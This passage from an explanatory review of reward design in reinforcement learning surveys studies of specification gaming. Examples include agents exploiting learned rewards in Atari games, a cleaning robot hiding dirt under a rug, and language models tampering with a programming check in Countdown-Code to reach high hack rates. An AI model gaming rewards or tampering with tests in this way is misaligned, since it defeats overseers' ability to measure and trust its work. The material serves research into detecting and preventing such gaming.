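Comparing whole games still may not determine how much a draw is worth. A judge who always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss gives the same answers whether a draw is worth almost as much as a win or barely more than a loss. If the judge sometimes errs, the error rates determine the fitted value. Suppose the judge chooses a win over a draw 99 percent of the time, and a draw over a loss 95 percent of the time. To match these rates, the fitted reward for a win must be $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ above that for a draw, and the reward for a draw $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ above that for a loss. The agent should then give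 up a guaranteed draw for any gamble between a win and a loss that wins more than 39 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Nobody chose this attitude to risk, but the designer could find out what people prefer by asking them to compare sets of games, such as ten draws against four wins and six losses.

Ibarz and colleagues describe the same difficulty with game scores, since comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their agent scored about 500, while an agent trained on the real score reached 12,400. They explain that the comparisons did not capture how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. The agent also had little reason to surface, because the extra time to shoot while underwater outweighed a small penalty for ending the game. However, the gap in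 scores overstates the problem, because the other agent saw the true reward at every step.

### Features that merely accompany success

In a hypothetical example, a designer fits a reward model to finished Connect Four games. The model gives each game 0.4 for a win plus 0.15 for each of the agent's discs in the centre column. Good players often occupy the centre because many possible lines of four pass through it, so centre discs and wins tend to occur together.

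Suppose that every win in the data has at least two centre discs and every other game has at most three. The model then ranks all the wins above all the other games:

| Finished game | In the data? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Win with three centre discs | Yes | 0.85 |
| No win, five centre discs | No | 0.75 |
| Win with two centre discs | Yes | 0.70 |
| No win, three centre discs | Yes | 0.45 |

Testing the model on more games of the same kind would reveal no mistakes. But it scores a game with five centre discs and no win above a win with two centre discs. Such games are possible because a player can fill five of the centre column's six cells without making a line of four if the opponent holds the third or fourth cell.

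An agent trained on this score can do better by passing up an immediate win. Suppose it has two centre discs and can win now for a score of 0.7. If it first adds two more centre discs and then wins with probability $p$, its expected score is $0.6 + 0.4p$. Waiting therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ exceeds 1/4, even if the agent loses the rest of the time. Its average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, can fall from 1 to about −0.5. This is specification gaming, because a perfect optimiser of the fitted reward would do the same.

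The data do not determine the size of the centre bonus. With a reward of 0.4 for a win, any bonus below 0.4 per disc ranks all the games in the data correctly, but only a bonus below 0.08 ranks every possible win above every other game. One more comparison, between the two-disc win and the five-disc game, would lower the limit from 0.4 to about 0.13. If the designer had used the centre count as a potential instead, the size of the bonus would not have changed the objective.

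*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows that a wrong reward does not always produce bad behaviour. The researchers fitted a reward to moves in one simple gridworld, then added a second goal block. The learned reward's outputs changed significantly, yet agents trained on it earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. In another gridworld, with an object that destroys the goal, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to that object and earned a true return of 0. This would happen if, for instance, the learned reward favoured the goal's disappearance rather than the agent's arrival. So good results in one environment don't establish that a learned reward function rewards the right thing.

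### Behaviour that the data never covered

An agent's behaviour changes as it trains, so comparisons collected early may provide little information about its later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong by collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

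The experiment used 5,500 comparisons and three training runs. A program made the comparisons from the game's real score, so human error cannot explain the rallies. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the model had captured only part of the true reward. A likely reason is that an agent early in training loses many points and wins few, so its clips contain much more evidence about losing points than about scoring them.

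Whether to call this reward hacking depends on the definition. A rallying agent does better than a beginner that misses every ball, so its behavior would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the beginner were the base policy. But a designer who wanted the agent to win would still be disappointed.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested finished reward models. They normally collected up to 6,800 comparisons per game while the agent trained for 50 million steps. For this test, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They plot one run for each of these three games, and in those runs the predicted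 reward rose while the game score collapsed. This clearly indicates gaming, because an agent that was simply playing badly would have earned little predicted reward too.

Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent exploits when comparisons continued throughout training. When an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips being compared, so the judge could mark it down. Scores still sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong.

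These early results left open whether continued feedback produces a good reward or only steers one agent away from the faults it finds in the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore tested learned rewards mainly by training new agents on them. In one experiment, agents had to make a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer between rounds, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

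Most of the clips showed good running when training lasted 8 million steps in total, but they covered a wider range of performance when it lasted 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a new agent. If so, the new agents' failure is closer to weak play than to gaming, because the reward does not help them improve. Their returns under the learned reward would help distinguish weak play from gaming.

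The same paper has a clearer case in a small gridworld with two rooms joined by a doorway. The true reward is for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside room, and the network could output almost anything for it. McKinney and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training a new agent by trial and error. Some of these policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. They failed because some learned rewards were higher in parts of the outside room than anywhere inside, not because the policies were bad at maximizing the learned reward.

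Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this gridworld. Across 20 random seeds, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The networks tended to make different mistakes where they had no data. For example, if one network gives an outside cell a reward of 5 and the other four give it 0, the average is 1, which may be too low to attract the agent. Averaging helps less when all the networks learn the same mistake. If five models were fitted to the invented Connect Four games, all five could easily give too large a bonus for centre discs, because all the data contain the same pattern.

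### Judges who can be misled

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no reinforcement learning experience to compare clips of about 1.7 seconds, and told them to judge only what was visible. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. As a result, the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

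In Montezuma's Revenge, a game set in a dangerous underground maze, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. The game's score doesn't penalize death, but if avoiding death was part of what the judge wanted, the agent partly did as the judge asked. Ibarz and colleagues therefore distinguish between wrong labels and a judge whose aims differ from the game's score. They estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the human labels were mistakes. In tests with simulated judges, mistakes at this rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The human results are less certain than the simulated ones because only one training run per game was available for examining the human-trained reward.

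Short clips make it easier to mislead a judge. Suppose someone compares five-move clips of Connect Four and prefers the one in which the agent builds an open three, without noticing that the opponent can now force a win. The reward model may then learn a bonus for open threes, which would give the agent the same incentive to delay a win as a handwritten bonus. A judge who watches whole games can see who won, but a single judgment on a game doesn't identify which moves led to the result, so learning this would probably take more comparisons.

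The same human tendency to reward progress can also help. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and training on their comparisons produced a better agent than training on the game's real score. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better on average than the true one, perhaps because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. This is an advantage of shaping, but without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

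### Correcting a reward instead of starting from scratch

Many handwritten rewards are mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares learning a whole new reward with keeping the handwritten one and learning a correction, $g$:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between the agent's episodes and those of a reference policy, such as a set of simple rules. It then fits $g$ with the Bradley-Terry model and two extra penalties. The first penalty applies when the handwritten reward already ranks a pair correctly, and it discourages correcting the reward of either episode. The second applies when the handwritten reward ranks the pair wrongly, and it discourages changing the reward of the preferred episode, so the program mainly lowers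 the reward of the worse one. This suits a proxy that gives too much reward for some behaviour.

Suppose the centre-column score were a handwritten proxy. The reference policy wins with two centre discs and scores 0.7, while the trained agent finishes with five centre discs and no win and scores 0.75. A judge prefers the win, so the program would mainly lower the score of the five-disc game and leave the winning game's score alone.

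The experiments cover four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling traffic, and watering tomatoes in a gridworld. The last two are versions of tasks described earlier, with the tomatoes rearranged to make the gridworld harder. In each round, a program used the true reward to make 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task, and 6,241 in the pandemic task.

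The paper tests two ways of learning a reward from scratch. One follows Christiano and colleagues, and the other also penalises the agent for moving too far from the reference policy. It also tests two other ways of learning a correction, and a method that leaves the proxy reward unchanged but keeps the agent close to the reference policy. After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much higher true returns than any alternative in three of the four tasks, but in the traffic task they only matched learning from scratch. By the end, they matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks.

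These main results average three random seeds. The researchers later ran six more for each of the five methods that learn from comparisons. Except in the traffic task, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. This is a fairly weak criterion because a difference could appear in any of several rounds. But no alternative was significantly better than repair in any round after the comparisons began.

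The tomato task shows how learning from scratch can go wrong even with plenty of data. The true reward is for watering each tomato once. After about 1,800 comparisons, the program had seen many pairs in which the agent that visited more tomatoes was better. It learned to reward every step onto a tomato, including repeat visits, so the agent stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. A handwritten bonus for a repeatable event can be exploited in the same way. Further comparisons improved the agent's behaviour, then made it worse again, and a designer without access to the true reward would not know when to stop adding them.

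Learning only a correction did not always work either. One alternative method compared the agent's episodes mainly with one another. The agent kept heading for the sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along that route. The program raised the reward for those tomatoes and learned nothing about the others. The successful method avoided this by also showing the judge what the reference policy did. It worked about as well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests that the reference policy needs to behave differently from the agent but does not need to behave well.

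The comparison gives repair an advantage, because repair starts with a proxy that already contains useful information. When the researchers replaced the tomato proxy with a random network, repair no longer reached near-optimal performance. They suggest that learning from scratch is probably better when no informative proxy is available. Repair also became less effective in the same gridworld when they doubled the noise in the judgments. With the added noise, a comparison the judge would have got right 90 percent of the time was right only 75 percent of the time. All the comparisons came from the true reward, so the experiments do not test judges who consistently want the wrong thing.

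Repair can also stop too early. Suppose a reference policy draws, the agent wins slowly, and the designer wants quick wins. If the current reward already ranks the slow win above the draw, comparing the two won't lead the program to change the reward. The paper gives a similar example with four possible moves, in which the agent ends up better than the reference policy but never finds the best move.

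New agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, although much longer training made the insulin agent worse. These results are better than those McKinney and colleagues got from retraining, but the tasks and methods differ too much to credit the improvement to the handwritten part of the reward.

### Finding the errors before training

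A handwritten reward is often easier to check than a learned one, as the short calculation for the open-three bonus showed. A reward network has thousands of adjustable numbers, none of them labelled with a feature of the game such as the centre column, and its accuracy on past comparisons doesn't show how it will score new behaviour. McKinney and colleagues recommend regularly testing a reward network by training new agents on it, but this finds only the exploits that those agents discover.

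Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check a learned reward completely. A program can compute the reward in every position and work out the best policy under it against a given opponent. If that policy passes up wins, the designer can add comparisons that show the mistake and fit the reward again before training an agent. The same check is much harder in Connect Four. At a million positions a second, just computing the reward once for each of the 4.53 trillion positions would take about 52 days.

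## How much depends on the learner rather than the reward?

In tic-tac-toe, a program can compute the best policy under a given reward, which is the policy an ideal optimiser would follow. A real agent tries only some of the possible policies, and only for a limited time, so two rewards with the same best policy can still lead to different behaviour.

### How a limited learner settles on a policy

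Suppose an agent chooses among several openings against an opponent who always replies the same way. One opening wins, some draw and the rest lose. The agent keeps an estimate of each opening's value, starting at 0. It always plays the opening with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random.

If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, an opening that draws keeps its estimate of 0, level with the openings the agent has not tried. The agent therefore keeps experimenting until it finds the win. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 instead, a draw raises that opening's estimate to 1, above all the untried ones, and the agent plays it forever unless it has already found the win. Without discounting, both schemes set the same objective, but only the first reliably leads this learner to the best opening. Settling for the draw is weak play because it earns less reward than winning.

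Most learners also make some random moves, which favours behaviour that is easy to find by chance. An agent that moves at random 5 percent of the time soon finds an exploit that takes one unusual move. If a plan takes five unusual moves in a row, the agent has to move at random five times in a row, which happens about once in 3.2 million attempts. Those random moves also have to be the right ones.

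The discount factor is part of the objective, but it also affects what a learner can detect. A win ten moves away is worth 0.90 with a discount factor of 0.99 but less than 0.001 with a discount factor of 0.5, which is small enough for ordinary errors in the learner's estimates to hide.

Multiplying every reward by 10 never changes the ranking of policies, but it can change how an agent learns. Some agents choose each move with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the move's estimated return and $\alpha$ controls how random the agent is. With $\alpha = 1$ and two moves worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If the rewards are ten times larger, it picks the better one 99.995 percent of the time and hardly explores.

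### Goodhart's law in small environments

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. For a reinforcement learning agent, this would mean that training on a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in four kinds of small environment:

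- Gridworlds from 2×2 to 14×14 cells, where the agent can move or wait, and an episode ends in either of two opposite corners.
- Gridworlds of up to 9×9 cells with a cliff along one edge, where an agent moving beside the cliff may slip and fall.
- Environments with 2 to 512 states and random chances of moving from one state to another.
- Branching trees, where half of the final branches end the episode and the other half lead back to the start.

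The researchers also chose the rewards at random. In one scheme, states that ended the episode got rewards between 0 and 1, and all other states got rewards between −1 and 0. For each environment, they picked a true reward and an unrelated reward, set a share of the values to zero, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

They used one of the STARC distances to measure how far a proxy was from the true reward. This distance is an angle, which is 0° when the two rewards rank policies identically and 180° when they rank them in opposite order.

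They calculated policies from a complete description of each environment, rather than training agents by trial and error, and varied a setting for *optimisation pressure*. The policy ranges from nearly random at low pressure to the best policy for the proxy at full pressure. Since the proxy return rises with pressure, weak play cannot explain a fall in the true return.

The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. This figure includes drops of any size, and most were small. The proxies were made by mixing random numbers, which is not how designers write them, so the figure doesn't measure how often a handwritten proxy would fail.

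The size of the drop correlated most strongly with the angle between the rewards (0.29). More far-sighted agents had slightly larger drops, but the correlation with the discount factor was only 0.07. The share of states with a nonzero reward also mattered very little. This is the experiment's closest comparison of rare and frequent rewards, but setting some values to zero changed the content of the rewards as well as their frequency.

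### Why the true return turns around

The earlier comparison with map directions helps explain the drop. Suppose the true reward is for going north and the proxy is for going north-east. At first, walking north-east also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a fence running from west-north-west to east-south-east. The only way to get further north-east is to follow the fence east-south-east. Each metre along the fence gains 0.38 metres in the proxy's direction but takes the walker 0.38 metres south.

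A game limits what a policy can do. For example, once an agent takes some action every time it can, it has to find further proxy reward elsewhere. Karwowski and colleagues expect most learning algorithms to follow a roughly similar path, improving quickly at first and then more slowly as they reach more of these limits. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, the agent is less likely to lose true reward as it pursues the proxy within these limits.

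This picture suggests a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Using the earlier notation for returns and visit counts, with $J_1$ as the proxy return and $R_1$ as the proxy reward without the parts that cannot affect the ranking, training should stop when

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert.$$

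The left side is the proxy gain per unit of change in the agent's behaviour. On the map, with $\theta$ at 45°, the walker should stop when each metre walked gains less than 0.71 metres in the proxy's direction. Each metre gains 1 metre before the fence and 0.38 metres along it, so the walker stops at the fence.

If the bound on the angle is correct, this rule guarantees that the true return never falls during training. In the experiments it prevented every drop. But it often stopped the agent when more training would have helped. If the true reward had been for going east, which is also 45° from north-east, following the fence would have gained 0.92 metres east for every metre walked. The losses varied widely between environments:

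| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping early | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Gridworld with one penalty-free route | 41% | 37% |
| Gridworld with random rewards | 31% | 22% |
| Branching trees | 21% | 9% |
| Random environments | 10% | 0.1% |

In many of these cases, the average loss from stopping early is larger than the drops it prevents, so the rule makes sense mainly when a fall in the true return would be very harmful. The designer also has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects more broadly that early stopping limits how much reward an agent can gain, whether the agent earns that reward or gets it by hacking.

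Another option is to keep training but stop the agent's behaviour from moving too far from a base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that limiting changes in which states the agent visits works better than limiting changes in its action probabilities. If a Connect Four agent changes only its opening move, its action probabilities stay the same in every other position, but it may spend most of its games in positions the base policy never reached.

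### Are more capable agents more likely to game a reward?

A more capable agent can find better policies, but it can also find exploits that a weaker agent would miss. The earlier Connect Four agent, for example, gets 1 for a win and 0.3 for every move that leaves it with an open three. If it maximizes only its next reward, it takes an immediate win, because 1 is more than 0.3. If it looks two moves ahead, waiting one move and then winning is worth 1.25. Even with a 10 percent risk of losing, waiting is worth 1.06, so the agent waits and its average game result falls from 1 to 0.8.

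Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from a 2022 paper by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. Those researchers varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often got more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. This is worrying for testing, because good results with weaker agents may not predict what a slightly stronger one will do.

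The geometry gives one possible explanation for sudden shifts. In a two-state example by Karwowski and colleagues, a small increase in the angle between the rewards makes a completely different policy optimal under the proxy. An agent that optimises well enough then switches to that policy.

More recent results, mostly with language models, are mixed on whether larger or more capable models game specifications more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hack rate of 0.08 after training in a coding environment, while models from three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.45 to 0.50. In contrast, *SpecBench* (2026) finds that stronger coding models have smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests of the same software, although the gap never disappears.

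These findings are compatible if the weaker models had difficulty with different parts of the problem. Nearly all the models in *SpecBench* did well on the visible tests, so even weak ones could satisfy the proxy, and the hard part was writing software that really worked. Extra ability helps with the intended task in that case, but it makes gaming more likely when the exploit is the hard part.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a better reward reduces hacking at every model size, and that larger models also reduce it. The best combination, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 percent. In *SimHack* (2026), changing the model size, learning rate, number of attempts or prompt order changed when hacking began during training.

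### Rewards that suit only one learner

Designers usually adjust a reward until their agent does well. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers suspected that this process produces rewards that suit one learning algorithm and its settings but work poorly with others.

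The test used a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it is hungry unless it has just eaten. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

Each reward in the experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After removing some obviously wrong rewards, the researchers had 5,196 left. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each and ranked the rewards by the agents' total true score over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again.

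The rankings were almost unrelated. Booth and colleagues compared them with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on only 56 percent of pairs.

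Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards written by experts to compare Q-learning with three neural-network methods (DDQN, A2C and PPO). For most pairs of algorithms, the correlation was between −0.08 and about 0.12. The highest was 0.25, between PPO and A2C.

Some of these rewards were faulty, so an agent could have scored badly by optimising them well. But three of the rewards that Booth and colleagues mention have exactly the same content as the true score:

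| Hungry | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty | Average after eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

After eating, the agent becomes thirsty one time in ten, which gives the averages in the last column. Each reward therefore has one fixed average value for eating and a lower fixed value for every other step. All episodes have the same length, so all three rewards rank policies in the same order as the true score.

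But they did not work equally well. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward in the top row was the best of all 5,196, although an ideal optimiser would treat it and the one in the middle row identically. The middle one was the best with a discount factor of 0.5.

In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on the reward in the bottom row had an average true score between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. One likely reason is that nearly every step gives a reward of −1. These penalties can add up to −100 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only to −5 with 0.8. If the agent's estimates start at 0, they have to fall much further with 0.99 before they become useful. The agents that scored badly played poorly and had not found an exploit.

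Noise probably also lowered the correlations. One reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs each. In 30 more runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference is still large, but ten runs are not enough to rank rewards precisely.

### How experts go wrong

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score, but 97 percent of participants added rewards for something else. Only 47 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was the right one when the food and water were as far apart as possible.

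One participant's reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets close to 0.5 per step. A rough calculation without discounting suggests that fetching food brings about 0.6 per step if the food is three steps from the water, but about 0.4 if it is nine steps away. So the reward works in the easier layout, but in the harder one the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. That policy is specification gaming, and a better learner would follow it more reliably.

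The participants often made this mistake because they scored each situation by how good it was, without adding up the reward the agent could collect by staying in it. Booth and colleagues heard this reasoning from 83 percent of them, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Even participants whose rewards worked in the easier layouts often made them worse by changing them. Among the 22 who had tried more than one reward, 15 had discarded one that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly generous, since a single better result was enough. One participant tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which led to a total score of 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which led to 1,031. The proportions are similar, so the hundredfold increase in scale probably caused much of the drop. The study shows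 that a reward can fail because it sets the wrong objective or because it doesn't suit the learner, and the person adjusting it may not know which.

### Cleaning up or covering up

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Hilda Adwubi Osei, October 2026) combines harmless shaping with a deliberately faulty reward. It uses a 5×5 grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. A cleaning robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. The robot can carry only one unit of dirt, and vacuuming while on the bin drops the dirt in. The true reward is 1 for each unit that reaches the bin.

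The proxy comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covered cells count as clean. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the count rises by 1. It therefore gets the same reward for covering dirt as for picking it up, and nothing for putting it in the bin.

Before training an agent, Osei tested two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and reached the maximum sensor count of 24 every time, with a true reward of 0. The other took dirt to the bin and reached an average count of 23.9, with a true reward of 3.6.

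Osei then trained a neural-network agent on the proxy for 500 episodes of 40 steps, all on one layout. The agent also got potential-based shaping rewards for approaching the nearest dirt, or the bin when it was carrying dirt. Its final policy covered two units of dirt and delivered none.

The shaping left the best policies under the proxy unchanged, so it could not correct the fault. It may even have helped the agent find the exploit by leading it to the dirt, which it could then cover with a single action. Delivering the dirt to a bin four cells away in a straight line takes six actions: picking it up, moving four times and dropping it in. An agent choosing at random among its six possible actions at each step has a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing that sequence.

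When a proxy gives the same total reward for honest work and for an exploit, the agent is likely to learn whichever is easier to find. In this case discounting also favours the exploit. Suppose a second dirty cell is three steps from the first, and the bin is four steps from both. An agent that covers both units gets rewards at steps 0 and 4, for a discounted total of $1+0.95^4\approx1.81$. An agent that delivers the first unit cannot pick up the second until step 10, so its total is $1+0.95^{10}\approx1.60$.

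### What did the penalty fix?

Osei's remedy was to add a cost of 1 for each unit that the agent covers, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt then has one of four outcomes:

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
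| It stays on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy gain is the sum of the true reward and the cost. Adding up all four units gives

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

If the program ended an episode before the cost could exceed some limit $K$, the true reward could never be more than $K$ below the proxy gain. Osei proves this but did not train an agent with such a limit. Instead, the agent lost 2 points for each unit of cost. Without discounting, its total reward apart from shaping was therefore

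$$\text{proxy} - 2\,\text{cost} = \text{true} - \text{cost}.$$

With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the penalized reward would have equaled the true reward. So the penalty gave the agent the same information as the true reward, even though the agent never received the true reward directly. This is a good correction, but it requires the designer to know every exploit in advance. The two rewards would also be equal only if the agent handles one unit at a time.

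After 800 episodes, the penalised agent delivered two of the four units and covered none. Osei reports a final sensor count of 23 for both agents, but the proxy-only agent's count must be 22. The layout has 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one is the bin, so the count starts at 20. The proxy-only agent gained 2 and the penalised agent gained 3. The proxy-only agent gamed the reward, but not very well, since its final count of 22 out of 24 reflects only half of the available gain.

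The penalised agent's cost was 1 even though it covered nothing, so it must have been carrying a unit when time ran out. Osei nevertheless describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt. Failing to deliver the unit was probably weak play, because delivering it would have brought a higher return.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised agent also trained for 300 more episodes and drew half of each training batch from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei presents the demonstrations as part of the remedy and says that the other agent trained only on the shaped proxy, but it is unclear from the list of settings whether that agent had them too. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since Osei used one layout and reported one final policy for each agent.

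The demonstrations clearly mattered. In an earlier version, the program stored them with the agent's ordinary experience and gradually overwrote them. The penalty still made covering dirt unrewarding, but without the demonstrations the agent did not keep delivering dirt, and its true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent.

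## Does reward design matter in the same way for language models that play small games?

Demonstrations changed what Osei's cleaning agent learned from its reward. A language model brings far more prior experience to a game, because it has trained on enormous amounts of text, including the rules of chess, records of games and many descriptions of cheating. It may therefore recognise an exploit the first time it sees one, whereas an agent trained from scratch has to find it through its own moves.

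A language model can encounter a reward through training or through its *prompt*, the text it reads before it plays. In training, as discussed so far, a program scores the model's play and higher-scoring play becomes more likely. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes training a model this way on tic-tac-toe, with the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The model reads the board as text and writes its move. A prompt can instead describe a reward in words, for example by promising one for winning. The prompt is part of the state, as defined earlier, so changing its wording puts the same policy in a different state. An experiment can also combine the two by training a model on a numerical reward and describing that reward in the prompt.

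Experiments that change only the prompt therefore study task gaming, the sense of "reward hacking" that need not involve a faulty training reward.

### One faulty reward, different starting models

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) turned this game into a small programming task. The proxy reward is 1 if the model's answer passes a check that the model can tamper with. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, which a separate program can verify exactly.

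Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the proxy, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. Only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although a reliable hack would have earned at least as much reward.

The researchers then took the models that had not learned to hack and trained them to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Roughly 190 of these solutions, about 1.2 percent, cheated. They remained in the data because the researchers had followed the common practice of keeping every example that earned the proxy reward. After this imitation training, the models still hardly ever hacked. But after further training on the proxy reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates above 96 percent in the final tests, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

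Another experiment used 2,000 examples each time and varied the share that contained cheating. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hack rate levelled off at about 19 percent when 5 percent of the examples contained cheating, and at roughly 45 to 52 percent when 10 or 20 percent did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the hack rate reached about 80 percent at all three shares, and a larger share only made it rise sooner. The reward was the same throughout, so these differences come from what the models had learned beforehand.

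Prior knowledge did not stop language models from gaming the reward in the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues either. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward in text versions of these environments. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They suggest that the models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before discovering the safe one. Leike and colleagues' agents, which were trained from scratch, failed in much the same way.

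Çağatan and Zhao also tested larger models without training them on the gridworlds. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. This looks like the CoastRunners exploit but was at least partly weak play, since GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and averaged 24.1. The tomato gridworld is a clearer case, because the model with the higher visible reward did worse on the intended objective, which the hidden score measures. GPT-5-mini had a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

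### Combining a program's check with a learned reward

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) compares several training rewards on Countdown-Code. All versions started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after it had learned to imitate solutions by o4-mini. Some then trained on the faulty check, one on the true reward, and others on a learned reward, either alone or combined with the faulty check.

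The learned reward came from a *discriminator*, a second network that estimates the probability that an output is a demonstration rather than the model's own work. The discriminator kept training alongside the model. With the faulty check alone, the hack rate was above 96 percent. When the researchers multiplied the check's result by the discriminator's probability, the hack rate fell to 1 percent, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent, nearly matching training on the true reward. The learned reward alone led to little hacking, but the model barely improved at the arithmetic.

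During training on the product, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suspect that once hacks became common, the discriminator recognised them as the model's work. An ideal discriminator gives a type of output the probability

$$D = \frac{d}{d+m},$$

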